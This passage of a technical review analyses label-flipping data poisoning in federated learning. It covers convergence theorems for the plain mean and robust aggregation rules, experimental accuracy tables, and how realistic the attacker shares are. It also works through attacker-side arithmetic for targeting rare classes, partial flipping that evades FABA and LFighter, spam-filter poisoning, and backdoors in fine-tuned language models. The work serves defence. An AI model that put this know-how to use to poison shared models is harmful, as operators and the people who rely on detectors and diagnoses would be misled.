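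Theorems 7 and 8 bound the average squared length of the honest gradient during training, which Peng and colleagues call the learning error. It is zero when no small change to the model would reduce the honest clients' loss. Both theorems have the same form. With a suitable step size and momentum,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert^2 = O\!\left(r^2z^2 + \sqrt{\frac{(LF_0 + r^2\sigma^2)(r^2+1)\sigma^2}{T}} + \frac{LF_0 + (r^2+1)\sigma^2 + r^2z^2}{T}\right)$$

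where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random choice of examples and $O$ hides constant factors.

- Theorem 7 covers $\rho$-robust rules, with $r = \rho$ and $z = \xi$. It requires $\delta < \frac12$.
- Theorem 8 covers the plain mean, with $r = \delta$ and $z = A$. It holds for any $\delta$ below 1.

The last two terms shrink to zero as training goes on. The remaining error is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule and $\delta^2A^2$ for the mean, with the same constant factor of 15 in both proofs.

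Theorem 9 gives a limit for all algorithms that don't know which clients are honest. For any such algorithm, there are cases in which the error is at least of order

$$\delta^2 \min\{A^2, \xi^2\}.$$

If $A$ is at most a constant multiple of $\xi$, this matches the mean's error, so no algorithm can improve on the mean's worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

### Why the proofs work

The plain mean of all gradients is $(1-\delta)$ times the honest average plus $\delta$ times the malicious average. It therefore differs from the honest average by $\delta$ times the distance between the two, which is at most $\delta A$. A robust rule differs from the honest average by at most $\rho\xi$, by definition. (Random choice of examples adds some noise to both.)

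A gradient step still lowers the honest loss as long as its error is shorter than the true gradient. Progress can stop only when the two are about equally long, which is why the remaining terms are the squares of $\delta A$ and $\rho\xi$.

The proof of Theorem 9 uses two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose nine of ten clients send one kind of gradient and the tenth sends another. The tenth may be malicious, or it may be an honest client with rare data while one of the other nine is malicious. The server must return the same model in both, although the honest losses, and therefore the correct models, differ. The gradients of the two honest losses are $\delta\min\{A,\xi\}$ apart, so in at least one situation the honest loss has a gradient of at least half that size at the returned model.

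### How large the advantage is

According to the theorems, the mean should do better when $\delta A$ is smaller than $\rho\xi$. Peng and colleagues prove values of $\rho$ for the trimmed mean, FABA and centred clipping. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average of those remaining, once for each expected malicious client. Centred clipping works like norm bounding, but limits each update's distance from a chosen starting point instead of from zero. The last column below assumes ten clients, one of them malicious, and $A = \xi$.

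| Rule | Proven error limit, as a multiple of $\xi$ | With $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\delta$ | 0.10 |
| Best possible robust rule | $\min\{\delta/(1-2\delta),\ 1\}$ | 0.125 |
| FABA | $2\delta/(1-3\delta)$ | 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean | $3\delta\sqrt{R}/(1-2\delta)$ | 1.13 |
| Centred clipping | $\sqrt{24\delta}$ | 1.55 |

The trimmed mean's limit is lower for models with fewer than $R$ parameters. These limits are guarantees rather than measured errors, and some of the gaps between them may only reflect looser proofs. The limits for FABA and the trimmed mean grow without bound as the malicious share approaches one third and one half, respectively.

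With IID data, $\xi$ is close to zero and so is a robust rule's error limit, while the mean's limit is still $\delta A$. The same theorems therefore imply that robust rules do better than the mean when clients hold similar data.

### Testing the assumptions

A false label changes a gradient by only a limited amount, so $A$ is finite for label flipping. An attacker who boosts its update can make $A$ arbitrarily large, in which case Theorem 8 gives no guarantee.

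Showing that $A$ is close to $\xi$ is harder. For softmax regression with $K$ classes, Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is at most $2\sqrt K$ times the length of the longest average input vector on any client. If each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, $\xi$ is at least $(1-\frac1R)(1-\frac1K)$ times the length of the longest such vector among honest clients. With nine honest clients, ten classes and inputs of similar size, these factors are 6.3 and 0.8. So the proofs allow $A$ to be about eight times $\xi$, which would raise the mean's limit to $0.79\xi$, well above FABA's. The case for the mean therefore depends on the measured values of $A$ and $\xi$, which were close when each client held one class.

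The theorems also assume that clients compute gradients at the shared global model. The theorems therefore don't cover FedAvg with many local steps, which Tolpegin and colleagues used in their experiments.

### What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues used ten clients, usually including one malicious client. They trained softmax regression and a small two-layer network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In one attack, the malicious client changed every label $b$ to $9-b$. In the other, it gave each example the label with the lowest probability under the current global model.

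With softmax regression on IID data, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules, as the theory predicts. When class proportions varied moderately across clients, FABA and LFighter did best. When each client held a single class, the mean was the most accurate for all three models, and it generally remained so with two or three malicious clients.

They also varied how uneven the data was and what share of its labels the malicious client flipped, using the two-layer network on MNIST. The table shows accuracy when the malicious client flipped none of its labels and when it flipped all of them. A smaller Dirichlet parameter means more uneven data.

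| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped | Plain mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 94.37% | 93.62% | 93.90% | 93.61% | 94.02% |
| | All | 94.24% | 94.01% | 94.14% | 94.33% | 92.73% |
| 0.1 | None | 94.07% | 92.51% | 94.04% | 91.70% | 91.34% |
| | All | 83.27% | 83.05% | 94.26% | 94.49% | 80.54% |
| 0.05 | None | 94.68% | 93.17% | 89.76% | 86.17% | 87.63% |
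| | All | 85.73% | 89.50% | 93.84% | 93.74% | 81.06% |
| 0.03 | None | 94.26% | 92.99% | 86.34% | 85.17% | 85.23% |
| | All | 83.12% | 81.52% | 74.37% | 93.96% | 75.14% |
| 0.01 | None | 94.56% | 91.64% | 86.78% | 86.81% | 80.08% |
| | All | 85.05% | 82.78% | 77.31% | 81.62% | 72.58% |

When the malicious client flipped all its labels, the mean was the best rule only for the most uneven data. LFighter did best in four of the six cases, including one with parameter 5 that the table omits, and FABA did best in one. With a parameter of 0.1, LFighter scored 11 points higher than the mean, so uneven data alone doesn't make the mean the best choice.

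The mean did better when the attack was partial. It was the most accurate method in 15 of the 30 combinations in which the malicious client flipped some labels, and in all six cases without an attack.

Much of the mean's advantage on very uneven data comes from accuracy that the robust rules lose even without an attack. With a parameter of 0.01 and no flipped labels, the trimmed mean was already 14 points behind the mean. The attack then lowered the mean's accuracy by 9.5 points and the trimmed mean's by 7.5. The robust rules lose accuracy because they discard or shrink honest updates that carry rare classes, as in the last column of the numerical example.

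FABA and LFighter show this most clearly. With a parameter of 0.05, both were more accurate under a full attack than without one. Both methods always remove some clients. A client with only false labels is probably removed, but if every client is honest, the model may lose most of its examples of some digit.

An attacker can exploit this by flipping fewer labels. With a parameter of 0.03, LFighter's accuracy was 93.96% when the malicient client flipped all its labels but only 83.13% when it flipped each label with 80% probability. Plain averaging reached 91.59% against the weaker attack. With only ten clients, results can depend heavily on whether a rule removes the right one, so differences between neighbouring rows may be unreliable.

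### Why the source class may still be lost

Theorem 8 bounds the gradient of the honest clients' total loss, but this doesn't limit the error on any one class, because a model can misclassify a whole class and still have a small gradient.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, all clients hold IID data, and every source-class example has the same feature vector, of length 1. A model that confidently gives every source-class example the target label, but makes no other errors, has a squared last-layer gradient norm of about $(0.1 \times \sqrt2)^2 = 0.02$. Flipping one class gives $A \approx 0.14$, so the theorem's long-run limit is $15\delta^2A^2 \approx 0.3\delta^2$. With 40% of clients malicious, the limit is 0.048, which is above 0.02, so the theorem does not rule out such a model. With 10% malicious, the limit is 0.003, so the theorem rules it out in this simplified case. The limit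 reaches 0.02 when about 26% of clients are malicious.

In the one-class-per-client experiments, each of the ten clients held a single digit, so only the malicious client had examples of its digit, and there were no correct labels to offset its false ones. No aggregation rule could have produced a model that recognised that digit. The learning error also excludes that digit, because $f$ includes only honest clients' data. A rule can therefore rank first in this test even if the model misclassifies every image of the attacked digit.

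Peng and colleagues report overall accuracy but not source recall or attack success rate, and their attacks change labels in every class the malicious client holds. Their results support using the mean to protect overall accuracy on very uneven data, but provide little evidence about how it performs against an attacker who only relabels 1s as 7s.

### Networks without a server

The same four researchers later extended the result to training without a central server, where each client averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error of robust rules then depends on how the clients are connected, while the error of a weighted mean does not if the weights give every client the same total influence.

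A client with few neighbours can face a much higher malicious share than the network as a whole. Suppose one client in ten is malicious, and an honest client has two neighbours, one of them malicious. The honest client combines three models, including its own, so a third of them are malicious. FABA's guarantee no longer holds at that share.

In one experiment by Peng and colleagues, ten clients each held a single MNIST digit and one client flipped its labels. The weighted mean remained robust on both networks tested, while five robust rules became much less accurate on one of them and did worse than the weighted mean. Peng and colleagues state that they focus mainly on untargeted attacks, so the extension doesn't settle the question about the source class. It also isn't an independent check of the earlier result.

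### Choosing a rule without knowing the attacker

An operator who uses the plain mean has to trust that malicious clients can change only their labels, because a single scaled-up update can outweigh the rest in the average.

Norm bounding removes some of this risk. If the server clips every update to a length of at most $M$, a malicious update can lie at most $2M$ from the average of the clipped honest ones, however the client produced it. The server enforces the kind of limit that Theorem 8 assumes and still includes every client in the average. The choice of $M$ matters, though. In the uneven example, a limit of 1.5 left the malicious update unchanged and cut the only informative honest one from 4 to 1.5.

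## How serious the threat is in deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far give the attacker between 10% and 50% of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that nobody could control so many clients in a large service, and that poisoning does little damage at the shares an attacker could control. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard uses federated learning, so they had inside knowledge of such systems but also a stake in the conclusion.

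### What an attacker could control

Gboard has about a billion installations. The strongest attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed assume up to 25% malicious clients, which in Gboard would be 250 million Android devices. Some defences assume 50%. They compare the settings of earlier research on untargeted attacks with those they consider realistic:

| Setting | Realistic range | Earlier research |
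|---|---|---|
| Clients in a cross-device system | Thousands to 10 billion | 50 to 100 |
| Malicious clients, data poisoning | At most 0.1% | 20% to 50% |
| Malicious clients, model poisoning | At most 0.01% | 20% to 50% |
| False examples on each malicious client | Up to 100 times an honest client's average | About the average |

The limit is higher for data poisoning because the attacker doesn't have to break into the device's software.

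At an estimated price of about $25 per physical phone, buying 0.1% of a billion phones would cost $25 million and buying 25% would cost over $6 billion, before running costs. An attacker could instead use a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, but would have to hide it from anti-malware and anti-abuse services. Anyone who controlled that many phones could also make money more directly, by stealing login details or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server too and have no need to falsify labels.

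The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are specialists' judgements, drawn from surveys and discussions. They also depend on the operator blocking Sybils, which Shejwalkar and colleagues assume it does. Fung and colleagues assume instead that an attacker can get past any account check. If a system lets anyone register clients without proving that each one is a real device, an attacker may easily gain control of 0.1% of the clients.

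### Label flipping at one client in a thousand

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning with far more clients than usual. Their attacker relabels every example on the clients it controls. It either applies a fixed rule, which changes label $y$ to $C-1-y$ when the number of classes $C$ is even, or uses the label to which a stand-in model assigns the lowest probability. To strengthen the attack, the malicious clients pool their data and add noisy copies until each has tens of thousands of mislabeled examples.

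The table shows the results for 0.1% malicious clients and plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records sorted into 100 classes. The numbers of malicious clients and affected rounds can be calculated from the other settings.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Malicious clients | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| Clients sampled per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
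| Rounds with a malicious client | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| False examples on each malicious client | 20,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Accuracy without attack | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy under attack | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.3% |

Much of the robustness comes from client sampling. In at least 19 out of 20 rounds, every sampled client is honest, and their training repairs the damage from the other rounds.

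The published figures for FEMNIST are inconsistent. The introduction gives a two-point fall in accuracy, but a later section gives a fall of about five points, from 82.3%. The difference matters because Shejwalkar and colleagues elsewhere call a fall on FEMNIST from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. A competitor could gain from causing such a fall, and an operator with no benchmark might never notice it.

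Model poisoning did more damage with a tenth as many malicious clients. With 0.01% of clients malicious, it lowered accuracy to 73.4% on FEMNIST, 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on Purchase. Robust aggregation, including simple norm bounding, mostly kept the accuracy loss from either kind of attack below one percentage point, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

### Limiting each client's data

Much of the attack's strength comes from the amount of false data. Each malicious client held about 1,000 times as many images as an honest client, which averaged about 20 in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10. FEMNIST clients trained for five epochs in batches of ten, so an honest client with 20 images took 10 training steps per round, while a malicious client with 20,000 images would take 10,000. More training on false labels makes the update larger in magnitude and the local model less accurate on true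 data.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average amount of data to be the realistic maximum, because a phone can process only so much data in a round. Within that limit, they report negligible damage even when 10% of clients are malicious. Elsewhere they are less definite and describe the losses under plain averaging as "non-trivial and dataset dependent". They recommend capping the number of examples each client may use, a low-overhead defence that needs no special aggregation rule.

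A cap on the number of examples per client stops malicious clients from inflating their data, but it has no effect on ordinary label flipping, where a client relabels examples it already has without adding any. The server can't see the data, so the client's own software has to enforce the cap. An attacker who controls that software can ignore the cap, so it works only against attackers who can do no more than falsify data.

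The amount of data honest clients hold also affects how well poisoning works. Plain averaging withstood all the data poisoning attacks tested when honest clients held an average of 50 images each on CIFAR-10 or 200 each on FEMNIST.

### Systems with a few institutions

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that data poisoning has no effect on cross-silo systems, even with plain averaging. Their tests used 50 institutions, and the attackers were a small percentage of the people whose data the institutions hold, such as bank customers or hospital patients, rather than the institutions themselves. The false data was either spread evenly across the institutions or concentrated in a few. In one example, 50 attackers fill a single institution, which then has 2% of the weight.

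This describes a bank with some dishonest customers, but not a group of ten hospitals where one relabels its own data and has a tenth of the weight in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks by institutions unlikely because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would risk criminal liability. Their argument concerns model poisoning, which requires long-term control of an institution's systems. False labels could enter more easily, for example through one employee with access to the records. However, an institution can inspect its data and remove wrong labels, which nobody can do with data spread across private phones.

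Rare classes make small groups more vulnerable. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and one of them, a specialist centre, holds 600 of the 1,000 known cases of a rare disease. If the server uses FedAvg and the centre relabels its cases as healthy, $q$ is 60%, although only one client in ten is malicious. The other nine hospitals can't outweigh it, no matter how much other data they have.

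### What overall accuracy leaves out

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks and measured their effect by overall accuracy. If FEMNIST's 62 classes were equally common, misclassifying every example of one class would lower accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. The two-point fall on FEMNIST could therefore include the loss of an entire class. The attack relabelled examples from every class, so the damage was probably spread out, but only source recall could confirm this.

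Their measure also misses temporary damage, because it compares the highest accuracy the model reached in any round without an attack with the highest it reached under attack. If poisoning makes the model worse in one round and honest clients repair it in the next, the highest accuracy hardly changes. But an operator releases the model from one particular round, and Tolpegin and colleagues found that a single malicious client in the final round could greatly reduce recall for the attacked (source) class. Choosing the round with the best overall accuracy would help, but that round may not have the best recall for that class.

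In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues write that simple label flipping can plant a targeted backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although untargeted label flipping has no effect even on an undefended system. For the backdoor claim, they cite work by Wang and colleagues on unusual inputs, for which honest clients have few correctly labelled examples.

### How many phones a rare class takes

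Under the one-half model, the attacker has to control about half of the source-class data, however common the class is. For a rare class, that is a small amount of data. Suppose a million honest phones hold 100 examples each, and the server weights phones by their number of examples. The table shows how many malicious phones the attacker needs to match the honest source-class data.

| Source class as a share of honest data | Malicious phones with an ordinary mixture of classes | Malicious phones with 100 source-class examples each | Malicious phones with 10,000 source-class examples each |
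|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |

In this system, the realistic limit of 0.1% is about 1,000 phones. If those phones hold an ordinary mixture of data, they can't match the number of examples that honest phones hold for any class. If they hold only source-class examples, they can match a class that makes up 0.1% of the data or less. If each also holds 100 times as much data as an honest phone, they can match a class that makes up 10%.

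A cap of 100 examples per phone would rule out the last column, and the attacker would need 100 times as many phones. This is a stronger argument for data caps than the untargeted experiments provide. Weighting all phones equally in the average would remove the same advantage, though a malicious phone with more data could still train for longer in each round.

These numbers assume that every phone trains in every round. If one phone in 1,000 is malicious and the server samples 1,000 phones per round, about 37% of rounds include no malicious phone, and in those rounds honest phones repair some of the damage. The attacker must also find or fabricate enough convincing examples of a rare class. Even then, the model may not apply the false labels to new inputs. In the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, relabelling 64% of the circles changed few predictions.

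A class that makes up 0.01% of the data accounts for about one prediction in 10,000, so the attack is worthwhile only if those predictions matter to the attacker.

### A study that found false labels ineffective

The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* cites Bhagoji and colleagues' paper on boosted updates for the claim that dirty-label poisoning can be ineffective in federated systems. The citation appears in a passage on backdoors, but the experiment used no trigger. One client in ten added copies of a single sandal image, labelled "sneaker", to its data, and the global model's prediction for that image didn't change.

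The attack failed even with 1,000 copies, which made about one in seven of the client's examples false. It failed whether the copies were exact or each had a little random noise added to its pixels. Bhagoji and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 50 false examples were enough to fool a network trained in one place.

The one-half model would predict this failure. The ten clients together held about 6,000 correctly labeled sandals, so the 1,000 false labels made up only about 14% of all the labels on sandals. The experiment doesn't test an attacker who controls half of a class or attacks a class that few honest clients hold.

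Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, cite the same paper for the opposite conclusion, that a minority client can degrade a federated model through label flipping. The cited paper's successful attacks used boosted updates, so it isn't good evidence for that conclusion either.

### Network attacks labelled as harmless

If an intrusion detector labels even one network attack benign, that attack gets through. Muallem and colleagues simulated three organisations training a detector together on CICIDS2017, a dataset of normal and malicious network traffic. Each organisation held a different mixture of attack types, and one reversed up to 60% of its labels.

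| Labels reversed by the malicious client | Accuracy of the combined detector | Accuracy of the malicious client's own model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The combined detector was almost unaffected, but it didn't use FedAvg. Each client trained 100 decision trees, and the detector took a majority vote among all 300, so the 200 honest trees could outvote the malicious ones. Each tree also had only one vote however certain it was, whereas under FedAvg a very confident malicious model can shift the result by more than its share of the weight suggests. Muallem and colleagues expect measurable damage under FedAvg but haven't tested it, and their results come from a single simulation.

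The accuracy of 84.33% is puzzling. According to their formula, the malicious client reversed the labels of a random 60% of its examples, both benign and attack. Most examples of each kind would then have the wrong label, so a model that learned those labels well should misclassify nearly everything. The figure fits better if the client only relabelled attacks as benign, which is also how Muallem and colleagues describe the effect. Attacks make up about 20% of the traffic, so a detector that called everything benign would be right about 80% of the time and miss every attack.

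Muallem and colleagues suggest that the server test each client's model on a shared dataset and look for a drop in accuracy. They estimate that this would expose the malicious client once it reverses 40% of its labels. At 20%, its model's accuracy was within about 0.15 points of the honest models', so a small or narrowly targeted attack could go unnoticed.

*WeiDetect* (2025) proposes a defence for federated intrusion detection that scores clients' models on validation data and excludes the outliers. The attacker in its label-flipping tests chose the classes that the unattacked detector confused most often. Confusion is a poor guide to which classes are vulnerable, so a different choice might have made the attack stronger. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, another traffic dataset, the defended detector had an F1 score of 95.9% when the attacker poisoned 10% of the examples. (The F1 score combines recall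 with the share of positive predictions that are correct.) That score doesn't measure the harm the attack would do without a defence. On a third dataset, the defences Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME did about as well as *WeiDetect* at low levels of poisoning, so light attacks may not require a specialised defence.

### Disease, spam and credit

Kalapaaking and colleagues describe the threat in a network of hospitals. A server in each hospital trains an image classifier on images from its scanners, and an attacker tries to raise the error on particular classes. Their defence tests every hospital's model before averaging and removes those that look poisoned. It computes the test predictions under encryption to keep each hospital's model private.

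A test like this has to check each class separately, which is difficult for rare diseases. If 2% of 1,000 test scans show a tumour, each tumour missed among those 20 scans lowers recall by five percentage points. With so few cases, the test can reveal that a model misses most tumours, but not that its recall has declined slightly.

The attacker in this scenario can also scale up a model's parameters, which requires access that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider unrealistic for hospitals. An attacker who can only change diagnoses in the records has less power.

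Spammers would have a clear motive, and possibly easier access. If a mail provider trained its spam filter on users' devices, a spammer could open many accounts, send spam to them and mark it as legitimate. Those accounts could hold only source-class examples, which is most efficient for the attacker. The spammer could also target a narrow category of messages that honest users have few examples of, such as those advertising one product. The provider's checks on new accounts might then matter more than its aggregation rule.

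Shejwalkar and colleagues name three uses of federated learning in practice: Gboard's word prediction, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. Credit-risk prediction is closest to the label-flipping experiments because the model sorts borrowers into a few classes. A lender that relabelled defaulted loans as repaid could lead other lenders to approve bad loans. The dishonest lender would receive the same faulty model but would know not to trust it.

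### Fine-tuned language models

Operators also use federated learning to fine-tune existing models, which means training them further for a particular task. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that large language models overfit wrong labels more easily than other models, so label flipping may harm them more. It adds that fine-tuning usually involves few updates, so poisoned examples can have a large effect.

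There are reasons to doubt this prediction. Fewer updates also mean fewer rounds in which malicious clients can take part. In the sketch experiment, which also started from a trained model, label flipping had no effect when the attacker relabelled 21% of the source class. But that model classified images, and the clients trained only its output layer, which held 12,810 of its 970,762 parameters. A language model with many more trainable parameters might memorise false labels that this layer couldn't.

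Strict label flipping also applies only to some language tasks. If clients fine-tune a model to classify messages or reviews, an attacker can change the labels without changing the text. But when a model learns to predict the next word, its labels are the words of the text itself. Changing a word then changes both the label for one prediction and the input for later ones, so the attack is a broader kind of data poisoning.

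Backdoors have succeeded in next-word prediction. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that worked more than 90% of the time against plain averaging. That attack scaled the malicious client's update, so it doesn't show what false data alone could do.

### Whether attacks have happened

All the measurements in this section come from simulations. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that data from real federated services is proprietary, so they used public datasets and imitated the scale of a large service. Simulations can help estimate what an attacker could do with a given number of clients, but not how often anyone tries or whether anyone has succeeded.

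A lack of public reports wouldn't settle how serious the threat is, because the server never sees the labels and an operator might blame poor recall on difficult data. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar point about untargeted attacks: an operator that has never seen its model reach 85% accuracy may believe that 80% is the best it can do.

Some operators are better placed to notice an attack. According to Perifanis and Pavlidis, developers often train a model centrally on representative data before federated training. An operator that keeps some of that data can measure recall for every class before each release and compare it with the previous version's. A sudden fall in recall for one class would be a reason to withhold the new model, even though the operator couldn't tell from the test whether the cause was an attack or a change in honest users' data.
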